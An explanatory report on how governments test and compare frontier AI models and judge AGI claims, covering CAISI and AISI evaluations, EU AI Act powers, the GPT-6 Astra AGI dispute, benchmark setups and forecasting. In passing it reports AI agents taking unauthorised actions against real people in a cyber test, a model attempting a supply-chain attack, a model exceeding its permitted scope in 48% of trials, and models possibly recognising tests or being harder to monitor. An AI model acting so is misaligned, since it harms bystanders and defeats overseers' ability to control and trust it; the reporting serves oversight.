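CAISI's 2025 comparison covered more than ability. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than the American ones, were much easier to hijack, and repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. In the 2026 evaluation, however, DeepSeek V4 Pro was more cost-efficient than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. It ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

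For *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two institutes tested whether the model could write exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw. On 41 such tasks, leading American models ran code of their choice on the target 20 times, while Kimi K3 never did. The testers also used a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its 10 attempts, which may matter more to a company defending its network than the average does.

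#### What an eight-month gap means

CAISI combines the benchmark results into an overall measure of ability and plots the best American and Chinese models by date. A lag of eight months means DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as the best American model from eight months earlier. A lag in months is easier to grasp than a difference in points, but the same lag can represent very different gaps in ability. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every eight months, as AISI estimated for cyber in 2025, the leading model can complete tasks twice as long as a model eight months behind. At the UN panel's faster rate, a doubling every 4.6 months, it can complete tasks about 3.3 times as long.

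The lag also depends on the test. AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro's cyber abilities matched those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, a narrower gap than CAISI's. The two figures do not necessarily conflict, because AISI tested one domain and CAISI tested five. AISI had found a similar spread in 2025, when open models were four months behind on one general index and eight months behind on METR's longer tasks. AISI suggested that some developers tune their models for the popular benchmarks. Senator Jim Banks's question about "the gap" with China therefore probably has several answers.

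Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), published the day after Kimi K3's release, treated the model as proof that China could catch up quickly. The joint assessment does not refute this, since it covered only cyber capabilities, and a model can match its rivals at most office tasks while being much worse at hacking. Axios also noted Anthropic's accusation that Moonshot, which developed Kimi, and other Chinese laboratories had trained their systems on millions of exchanges with American models. If that is true, a small gap may partly reflect how fast a laboratory can copy rather than how fast it could advance alone.

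#### Why a ranking cannot show how close AGI is

A ranking compares models with each other, so it doesn't measure their distance from AGI, which would require a fixed standard. China could be eight months behind the United States whether the best American model was close to AGI or decades away. The gap could also close because American progress had stalled, and a reader who took the ranking as a measure of progress would mistake that stall for an advance toward AGI.

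The two purposes also call for different tests. To rank models, an institute needs tasks that some models pass and others fail, so it would sensibly drop a task that every model fails. But that task may be the most informative one for judging AGI. In Hendrycks and colleagues' assessment, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage. Those scores don't show which model is better, but they do identify an important ability that both lacked. An institute could therefore build an excellent set of benchmarks for comparing countries that leaves out the abilities that still separate all the models from people.

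CAISI's comparisons remain useful for answering questions such as whether an agency should use a Chinese model or whether export controls are slowing a rival. They also provide some of the evidence that the Pentagon's AGI steering committee needs about adversaries. But the committee would also need a separate assessment of how far the leading models fall short of its chosen definition of AGI.

### The EU's powers to inspect models

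In the European Union, the AI Act gives the European Commission's AI Office the right to test general-purpose AI models. The office supervises the companies that provide these models, and under Article 91 the Commission can require them to hand over technical documents and other information. If that information is not enough to judge whether a company is following the rules, Article 92 allows the office to evaluate the model. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a "systemic risk", meaning a risk from the most powerful models that could affect the whole EU. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can demand access to the model, including its source code.

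A scientific panel of independent experts supports the office. Under Article 90, the panel can send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or belongs in the most powerful category and should carry extra duties. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand from a company any information the panel needs for its work. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

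These powers are much stronger than AISI's but serve a narrower purpose. Evaluations must concern compliance or systemic risk, and the Act does not require the AI Office to judge whether a model is close to AGI. Because the Act does not cover models still used only for research, AISI can see some models before the EU could demand access, if their owners agree.

### Access depends on consent

Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and depends on the goodwill of the leading laboratories. It is not asking for new powers either. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" and wants to develop standards with industry. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, says the institute is in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow.

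A good argument for the voluntary arrangement is that a company that trusts the testers may switch off safeguards for them, explain how the model works and give them access before release, all of which are harder to obtain by legal order. But the company can also limit what the testers see. AISI, for example, often cannot retrain a model for a particular task, so it may underestimate what a determined user could achieve. Dependence on companies could also make an institute reluctant to embarrass them. AISI's record offers some reassurance, since it has reported defeating every system's safeguards and has named OpenAI's models in its most worrying cyber results.

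The most serious gap is models that companies keep for themselves. Sarma and colleagues expect any AGI to exist first inside the company that developed it, and AISI's letter describes companies using AI in-house to build its successors. An institute that sees a model a few days before launch may be months late learning what it can do. Burnham's proposals of November 2026 would address this by having independent experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", check how developers manage risks. The proposals are so far principles for discussion ahead of Britain's G20 presidency, and no company has to comply with them.

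### Secrecy

AISI says in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that for its first two years it shared its results mainly with other parts of government and with AI companies. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) presents the move to public reporting as a way to "cut through hype and misinformation". But the *Frontier AI Trends Report* does not name the models or companies behind its scores, and AISI withholds the details of its most dangerous tasks.

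Some of this secrecy is sensible, because a published test of virus recovery could help someone recover a virus, and developers could train their models on published questions. But secrecy also prevents other governments from repeating the tests, and readers cannot tell whether a rising line reflects the whole industry or one unusually good model. Companies can withhold evidence too. Liam Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

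### Staff and secure facilities

AISI pays less than private companies, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it has still been effective at bringing technical talent into government. It also needs secure places to test models. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later examined why one model, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). By October the institute had changed its security arrangements and said more work remained. As models become more capable, governments will need better containment as well as harder tests. A country just starting an institute may find containment more difficult than designing the tests.

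The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found workforce problems in the Pentagon's efforts to use AI responsibly (*Artificial Intelligence*, 14 October 2026). *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office in charge of those efforts had filled three of its 10 authorised posts as of February 2026. The Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI across the department at the time. The office does not assess progress toward AGI, so its vacancies show only that a government can create AI oversight posts and leave them unfilled.

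The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer leads the team responsible for the department's planned AI assessment framework. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (reproduced by AGORA, 2025) requires the framework to include procedures for using other agencies' assessments. The team could therefore use CAISI's results instead of hiring its own testers for every model.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that the administration plans to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the President's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The move could bring test results to decision-makers faster, but it would also put the people who run the tests closer to the politicians who want to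 announce that America is ahead.

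## Why do tests disagree about whether AGI has arrived?

Tests disagree about AGI because they measure different abilities, under different conditions, and compare the results with different groups of people. Better testing can remove some of the disagreement, but the rest comes from questions that the definition of AGI leaves open. Both kinds of disagreement affected the argument over GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. Astra scored 99.9% on a well-known set of reasoning games, 62.7% on the same games with different software around the model, and 65% on a sample of real office work.

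### What Brockman and Huang said

At a briefing for reporters, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was asked whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI. He said, "I think it might be about this model", and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* quotes a plainer statement: "For me personally, I do think we're there." But The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that he left readers to decide for themselves whether the model qualified. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he called AGI "this blurry thing" and thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross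 "most people's AGI threshold".

On 6 September, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X without qualification: "From ChatGPT to o1 to Astra in 4 years. AGI has arrived." *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"* (Duprey, 2026) reproduces the rest of the post, which congratulates OpenAI and says that more than 100,000 Nvidia chips were used to train Astra and another 400,000 are on the way. An earlier version, which Huang deleted, gave 300,000, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). Either figure describes the effort that went into training the model and is not evidence of what it can do.

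Huang's view of the term had changed within two weeks. On 26 August he told investors that "for many tasks" AI had already achieved AGI, and called such milestones "kind of senseless at this point". TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that he had also announced AGI earlier in the year, citing popular AI agents. Nvidia supplied the chips for Astra and invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Huang could be right despite having so much to gain, but he gave no way to check his claim.

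Neither Brockman nor Huang named a test, and the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) finds that neither gave a definition or a standard of evidence. The Next Web, however, thinks Brockman was using OpenAI's phrase about systems "generally smarter than humans". Even if he was, the phrase is too vague to serve as a test.

### Astra against eight standards

The AGI Society, a research association, compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed since the 1950s. The results are very uneven. OpenAI reports 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These percentages have no common scale, but people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived could each cite one of them to make a convincing case.

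In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave Astra real tasks from their workplace, the research group Epoch AI. Scientific American describes the "coffee test", often credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. The table applies these standards and some of the definitions from earlier sections.

| Standard | What it requires | Evidence on GPT-6 Astra | Result |
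|---|---|---|---|
| Generality alone | Handling open-ended requests in language | It does this, as earlier language models did | Met |
| ARC Prize's definition | Learning any skill a person can, as efficiently | 62.7% or 99.9% on one set of games | Not shown |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | 65% on Epoch AI's tasks; no test of most occupations | Not shown |
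| Well-educated adult | Matching one across ten cognitive domains | No score found | **Evidence missing** |
| Imitation Game | Conversing like a person | Earlier GPT models only | **Evidence missing** |
| Lovelace Test | Creating something that its designers cannot explain from its design | Earlier GPT models only | **Evidence missing** |
| Coffee test | Making coffee in a strange kitchen | Astra is software and has no body | Not met |
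| Economic effect | World growth of 10% | Huang spoke three days after the launch | Not met |

The loosest standard is the only one Astra clearly meets. Models from 2023 met it too, so that standard cannot explain why anyone would announce AGI in September 2026. Senator Rounds's bill requires only the "potential" to match people, and nothing in the table would rule Astra out under it.

The missing evidence is more surprising than the failures. The ten-domain score is the closest thing to a full examination, and it would be especially useful to know whether Astra still scores zero for long-term memory storage.

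The AGI Society also warns against crediting Astra with the work of other systems. Within days of Astra's launch, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger, unreleased model found the proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and check it. The proof is therefore much weaker evidence about Astra, the product Brockman and Huang were discussing, than about the unreleased model.

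Some of the argument is about what to call a mixed record, between people who may agree about almost everything the models can and cannot do. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, replied to Huang that he had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus pointed to ten hard tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had listed, and said they would treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* takes the view in its title and objects that several of the tasks are closer to superintelligence. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, called a later rival, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, "jagged AGI", as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

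### ARC-AGI-3 and its two scores

The 99.9% comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games. The player gets no instructions and must explore, work out the goal and the rules, and plan a solution. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". The score therefore depends on both whether a player finishes and how few actions it needs. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill, and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it.

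ARC Prize tested Astra in two setups. In the standard one, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. In the other, an adapter for OpenAI's models also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the game record when it grows too long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
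| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

The setup mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Astra did better with the adapter and reasoning effort set to none than it did without the adapter at maximum effort, and it cost less to run.

OpenAI had noticed the same effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The setup also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Fixing both problems raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% without any change to the model.

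A widely shared comparison soon mixed the two setups, putting Astra's 99.9% with the adapter beside Sol's 7.8% in the standard setup. The Next Web made the same mistake in its launch coverage, as it admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, so changing the model accounts for 54.9 points of the 92.1-point gap, and adding the adapter accounts for the other 37.2. The comparison therefore overstated the new model's improvement, which was still very large.

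#### Which score is the right one?

The setups differ mainly in what the model can remember, roughly as a person who remembers the past hour differs from one who has only a notebook. The dispute over Astra's score is therefore a version of the older argument about whether an AI with a searchable archive has a memory or only a workaround. Brockman told Stratechery that the mechanism is a detail, and that what matters is whether the system can learn from its user and adapt. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard setup.

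Burnell and colleagues favour testing whole systems, but they acknowledge that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the software around it. They compare this to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. A ministry that wants to know what Astra could do in its offices should probably use the higher score, because OpenAI's products include the features in the adapter. It should use the lower score to compare models from different companies. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

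Astra achieved the higher score with the adapter and maximum reasoning, using fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way. ARC Prize still says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* quotes the AI researcher Toby Walsh, who thinks the benchmark covers one part of intelligence, and that "general" probably means "there will never be a single test".

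How Astra compares with humans also depends on the human standard used. ARC Prize says that humans can solve all of the games, which suggests that Astra's score of 62.7% without the adapter falls well short of what people can do at their best. But Astra may still have beaten the average person. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, since many people take a roundabout route or give up. This comparison is not exact, because ARC Prize tested Astra on a different, semi-private set.

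Claude Fable 5.2 has since overtaken Astra on the standard setup, scoring 79% according to Mowshowitz. Anyone who compared that score with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different setup, would think Astra was still well ahead.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Staff at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tested whether AI could do their jobs. Hong and colleagues collected tasks that Epoch does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the models' work by the standards they apply to people. The tasks require a model to gather background information and use several tools, which few benchmarks do. In October 2026 the two top-scoring models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, each averaged 65%.

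In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and settled for their first attempts. They also had trouble identifying the important findings and preferred their own output to better work by people. An employee who could not tell good work from bad would need constant supervision, even if they worked quickly.

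GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, the same as its predecessor in October, while Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Yet the two models are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. The index can hide such differences. In September, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

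Epoch's results come from a single employer with an unusual line of work, so a hospital or a tax office might get different ones. The choice of tasks can also change how models rank. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 206 professional tasks in fields such as law, finance, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, despite doing badly at software engineering. Kan and colleagues picked the fields where they expect advanced AI to matter most, and deliberately left out others, including government and real estate. That is sensible for following the leading models, but a test of "most economically valuable work" could not exclude whole industries on the grounds that AI seems unlikely to transform them.

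Epoch's standard is also higher than many definitions of AGI require. A randomly chosen well-educated adult would probably not meet a research group's standard for its own staff either. The November results are strong evidence that these models can't replace professionals, but weaker evidence that they fall short of ordinary people.

### Ceilings and floors

A model's ceiling is the best it can do, and its floor is what it can be relied on to do every time. Most benchmarks come closer to measuring the ceiling. Astra's 99.9% with the adapter, for example, is its best result from six levels of reasoning effort. The lowest was 96.7%, so the choice of level made little difference. On the standard setup, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, so the best score was a poor guide to the others.

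To measure the floor, a test would have to repeat each task with small variations and give credit only when the model succeeded every time. Small error rates add up quickly when a job has many steps. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will complete 20 steps without a mistake only 0.97²⁰, or about 54%, of the time. This is a rough guide, because real errors tend to cluster on particular questions and a good system catches some of its own. But it helps explain why a model can do almost perfectly on short questions and still disappoint an employer who gives it longer jobs.

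#### Time horizons

METR's time horizon measures how well AI models do on longer pieces of work. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length means the time a skilled person needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that METR timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave AI models the same tasks. METR's figure of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, discussed in AXRP's *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), is therefore the time skilled people would need, and the model may have finished much sooner.

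To find the horizon, METR fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the length of the task. One way to write it is:

Chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*]

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon and *b* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half.

The same curve shows how much a model's time horizon depends on the reliability required. In a November 2026 update on the skills that matter for AI research, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. Suppose, for illustration, that *b* is 1. A model with a 27-hour horizon would then succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 6 hours 45 minutes, and 95% of the time on tasks of about 85 minutes. A newspaper could truthfully report that this model can do three days of skilled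 work, while a hospital that needs 99% reliability could justifiably trust it only with tasks of up to about 16 minutes.

Progress has been very fast by this measure. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and METR now estimates that horizons double every 3.6 months. On its coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested. However, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the original tasks took human contractors eight hours or less, so they could not be used to reliably estimate the horizon of a model that succeeds at nearly all of them.

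These results seem hard to reconcile with Epoch's finding that no model met its employee standard. The most likely explanation is that the tests cover different kinds of work. METR's 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, which also allow developers to train models intensively on such tasks. Planning a research project has no set answer to check against. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the common inference from METR's graph that AI will replace knowledge workers, partly because the tasks are unrealistic. This criticism is fair for office work in general, but it applies less to software, where the tasks are closer to the job and faster progress could speed up AI research itself.

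Governments need to know both the best a system can do (its ceiling) and the worst (its floor), because different decisions depend on each. A security agency should watch the ceiling, since a single success at breaking into a power grid may be enough to cause harm. *General capability and capabilities generally* makes a similar point about scientific breakthroughs, where any success rate above zero could be transformative and later improvements matter much less. A benefits office that wants AI to decide claims needs to know the floor.

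### What better testing can fix

Tests sometimes disagree because of ordinary faults in measurement. The simplest is running a test too few times. Burnell and colleagues warn that a system can produce very different results when it repeats a complex task, so testers can repeat tasks and publish the spread of results. Differences in setup can also cause disagreement, and testers can address this by reporting every setup they used, as ARC Prize does.

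Lasting fixes for saturation are harder to find. GPT-5.5 scored only 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3, but by the day of Astra's launch Brockman was describing the benchmark as "now saturated". ARC Prize is already considering what the next one should measure, including whether AI can improve itself and innovate without a set goal. Replacing a saturated benchmark makes it possible to distinguish between models again, but it also creates a bias. Designers choose tasks that current AI cannot do, so AGI tends to look distant on a new benchmark and close on an old one. If an official compares a score from a two-year-old test with one from a two-month-old test, the difference may mostly reflect the tests' ages.

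Developers can also train models on tasks that resemble the test. Hong and colleagues compare this to teaching a pupil to pass the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Keeping the questions private prevents a model from memorising the answers, but developers can still train it on public tasks of the same type, such as the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. The best defence is to vary the form of the tasks as well as their content. If a model does well only on the familiar form, its score probably reflects practice.

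Models that recognise a test are a worse problem, because the usual remedies may not work. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built an evaluation to see whether a model facing a very hard task would go beyond its permitted scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. Astra's behaviour may have greatly improved, or it may sometimes have recognised the situation as a test, since the incident was widely reported. The score alone is not enough to tell which. Axios reports that OpenAI admitted Astra was harder to monitor in evaluations of whether it could evade oversight. More realistic tests would help, as would comparing test results with records of real use. Recognition matters less for tests of ability like ARC-AGI-3, because a model that recognises the test still has to solve the game.

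Testers can measure messy work too, but it takes a lot of labor. Kan and colleagues needed 14 specialist partners to produce their 206 tasks, and Epoch's staff marked the November results by hand. Governments are well placed to help because they employ people in hundreds of occupations and could supply real assignments with the private details removed. Expert markers will sometimes disagree, but their scores are often still more useful than exact scores on less relevant tasks.

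### What the definition has to settle

Better tests cannot determine whether AGI must be able to do physical tasks, such as making coffee, because that depends on how AGI is defined. Astra has no body, which rules it out under a definition that includes physical tasks but is irrelevant under one limited to computer work. The OECD's experts included robots in their scales and Hendrycks and colleagues did not, but neither group made a measurement error.

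Results also depend on which people the AI is compared with. ARC Prize used the general public, METR used people with relevant expertise, and Epoch used its own standard for staff. Astra outperformed the general public but did not meet Epoch's standard. Both results can be true, and a better sample would not change that. Someone has to decide whether AGI means matching a typical person or a professional in each field, and how often the AI must succeed. Changing the required success rate alone can reduce a measured time horizon from 27 hours to 16 minutes.

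Researchers also disagree about whether performance matters at all. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be much more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would still learn and reason much better. Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra, finds that it only does faster what he could do himself and that it lacks a creative spark. Evidence might answer Goertzel's objection if researchers could agree on what would count as a creative spark. A higher score on any of these tests would not answer Bach's, because a model that had read the entire internet could get every answer right and still not be intelligent in his sense.

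## How do governments judge when AGI might arrive?

Official bodies mostly avoid giving a date for AGI. The OECD and the British government publish scenarios for 2030 instead, and the US intelligence agencies do not seem to have published an estimate. An official who needs a date has to take it from surveys of researchers, prediction contests, mathematical models or the companies that develop AI. Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, relied on the companies for a forecast in 2025, and by that November more than 200 scientists and scholars had asked her to retract it.

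### Forecasting methods

In their April 2026 review of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues found that estimates had moved earlier under each of the main methods. The table gives the central estimates, which are mostly the dates by which forecasters saw a 50% chance of success.

| Method | Target | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | High-level machine intelligence | 2060 (made in 2022) | 2047 (made in 2023) |
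| Survey of AI researchers | Full automation of labour | 2164 (made in 2022) | 2116 (made in 2023) |
| Metaculus, a forecasting website | AGI, under the site's own criteria | About 2070 (made in 2020) | About 2033 (made in early 2026) |
| Model based on the human brain | Transformative AI | About 2050 (made in 2020) | About 2030 (made in 2025) |

Surveys collect the views of people who know the technology well, but people who know how to build AI don't necessarily know how to forecast it. Armstrong and Sotala, whose work Sarma and colleagues cite, analysed 95 past predictions and could not distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from predictions that had already failed. They also found, in a small dataset, that forecasters tend to put AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they make the forecast. The 2023 survey was the latest large one when Sarma and colleagues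 wrote, and it predates the first reasoning models.

Prediction contests react much faster. Metaculus combines its users' forecasts and scores them for accuracy, and it has a good record on specific, short-term questions. But it can only score forecasts on questions that can eventually be settled, so its criteria for AGI are easier to meet than many definitions. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes its dates too early compared with those from surveys. Betting markets also suffer because few people want to tie up money for decades, and someone with a stake in an AI company could cheaply move the price in a market with little trading.

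Analysts can also extend a measured trend. Sarma and colleagues reported that AI agents might complete week-long projects by the late 2020s if METR's time horizon kept doubling every seven months, or by late 2026 or early 2027 if a recent acceleration lasted. The faster forecast looks about right. METR's latest figures put the horizon at 27 hours, doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach a 40-hour working week in about two months, at least for tasks with checkable answers, though the trend may not continue.

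#### Models of computation and of AI research

The best-known model, which Ajeya Cotra built for Open Philanthropy, starts from the human brain. It uses the brain's computing capacity to estimate how much computation it would take to train a comparable AI, then projects when a developer could afford that much. Estimates of the brain's capacity differ by several orders of magnitude. A simplified calculation shows how much this matters:

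Extra years = log *k* ÷ log *g*

Here *k* is the factor by which the estimate of required computation increases, and *g* is the factor by which available computation grows each year. Training computation for leading models has grown roughly four to six times a year since 2010. At fourfold growth, a requirement 1,000 times larger delays the forecast date for AGI by only about five years. If growth slowed to a doubling every two years, the delay would be about 20 years. The assumed growth rate therefore deserves as much scrutiny as the figure for the brain.

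Tom Davidson's model adds a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Suppose AGI needs ten more years of research at today's pace. If AI makes research 10% faster each year, the work takes a little over seven years, and at 50% it takes less than four and a half. Davidson found that the step from AI that slightly speeds up research to AI that can replace researchers might take a few years rather than decades.

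Nobody outside the companies knows the rate of acceleration, because the best data on it are in their internal records. Sarma and colleagues point out that more automation may not speed up progress, because developers might need it just to maintain the current pace if further advances keep getting harder. Independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce either Cotra's model or Davidson's.

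#### How much the agreement is worth

Sarma and colleagues rate the general movement toward earlier dates as a robust signal and any specific date as a weak one. That seems right, but the methods are less independent than they look. Forecasters read each other's work, use the same data on computation, and often belong to the same social networks as developers. To support its conclusion further, the review cites an "independent European policy assessment", *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, in which Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) consider AGI plausible between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. But RAND published both reports, several contributors to the European report belong to the RAND centre that produced the review, and the two teams used much of the same evidence.

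Some forecasters have also moved their dates later. In late 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, changed his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030, still far earlier than most forecasts made five years earlier.

Nobody can yet score forecasts of AGI itself, but forecasts of smaller milestones can be scored. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of them put it at 81% and another quarter at 30%. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof resolved the question in September 2026, more than 13 years before the deadline. One common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and a lower score is better. The experts who said 81% score (1 − 0.81)², or about 0.04,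 and those who said 30% score (1 − 0.3)², or 0.49. One result could be luck, but scores on several dozen such milestones would give a government a much better idea of whose AGI forecasts to trust.

### How wording moves the date

The 2023 survey produced very different dates for two questions that seem to mean the same thing. The median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A newspaper in 2026 could therefore truthfully report either that researchers expect machines to match people in 21 years or that they expect machines to take over people's work in 90.

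Sarma and colleagues attribute some of the 69-year gap to deployment, since businesses would have to adopt the technology after laboratories had invented it. But jobs consist of tasks, and if machines could do every task better than people, 69 years seems a very long time to wait for the last job to be automated. The wording probably explains much of the difference. Sarma and colleagues also define the easier milestone, high-level machine intelligence, inconsistently. In one place it means machines outperforming humans at every task, and in another it means machines doing most professions at least as well as a typical person, which is much easier to meet.

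Framing the question differently can move the median forecast by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. That is about as large as the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Before treating a new survey as evidence that AGI has come closer, an official should check that it asked the same question as the previous one.

People can also cite a survey as evidence on a question it didn't include. In early 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, reported a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) cited this as a good reason to doubt that AGI was near. But the question was about a method, not a date. A researcher who expected a better method within a year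 could have answered "very unlikely" and still expected AGI by 2027.

The AAAI survey is now mainly useful as a record of opinion before the models of 2026 were released. Progress since then does not show that the majority were wrong, because developers have changed their training methods as well as using more computation. The survey's other main result is less dated because it concerned priorities. When asked what the field should aim for, 77% of respondents preferred AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits to the direct pursuit of AGI.

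### Scenarios instead of dates

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the OECD, describes four plausible scenarios: AI progress could stall, slow down, continue or accelerate. The Northlines reports that the experts consulted for the paper had little confidence in their ability to predict the rate of progress, and that the evidence was too weak to rule out any scenario. The paper draws on the OECD's nine capability scales, and the OECD says the paper also contributed to the 2026 International AI Safety Report.

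*AI 2030 Scenarios*, from the British Government Office for Science (GO-Science), describes five scenarios that combine different levels of AI ability with different social and political conditions: Slow Burn, Open Frontier, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. In Take-Off, AI outperforms human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2030, which would satisfy most cognitive definitions of AGI. The economy grows substantially, but many people lose their jobs, countries and companies neglect safety as they race each other, and AI systems with unintended goals pose severe risks.

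The one general prediction in GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, the web version of the work, is that AI's abilities will keep increasing and that by 2030 AI will probably work more autonomously and handle a wider range of professional tasks. The document does not commit the government to any of the five futures and carries the notice "not a statement of government policy". The OECD paper has a similar disclaimer, which says that the views are those of Hobbs and colleagues, not of the organisation or its members. These notices let officials discuss human-level AI by 2030 without appearing to announce that it is coming.

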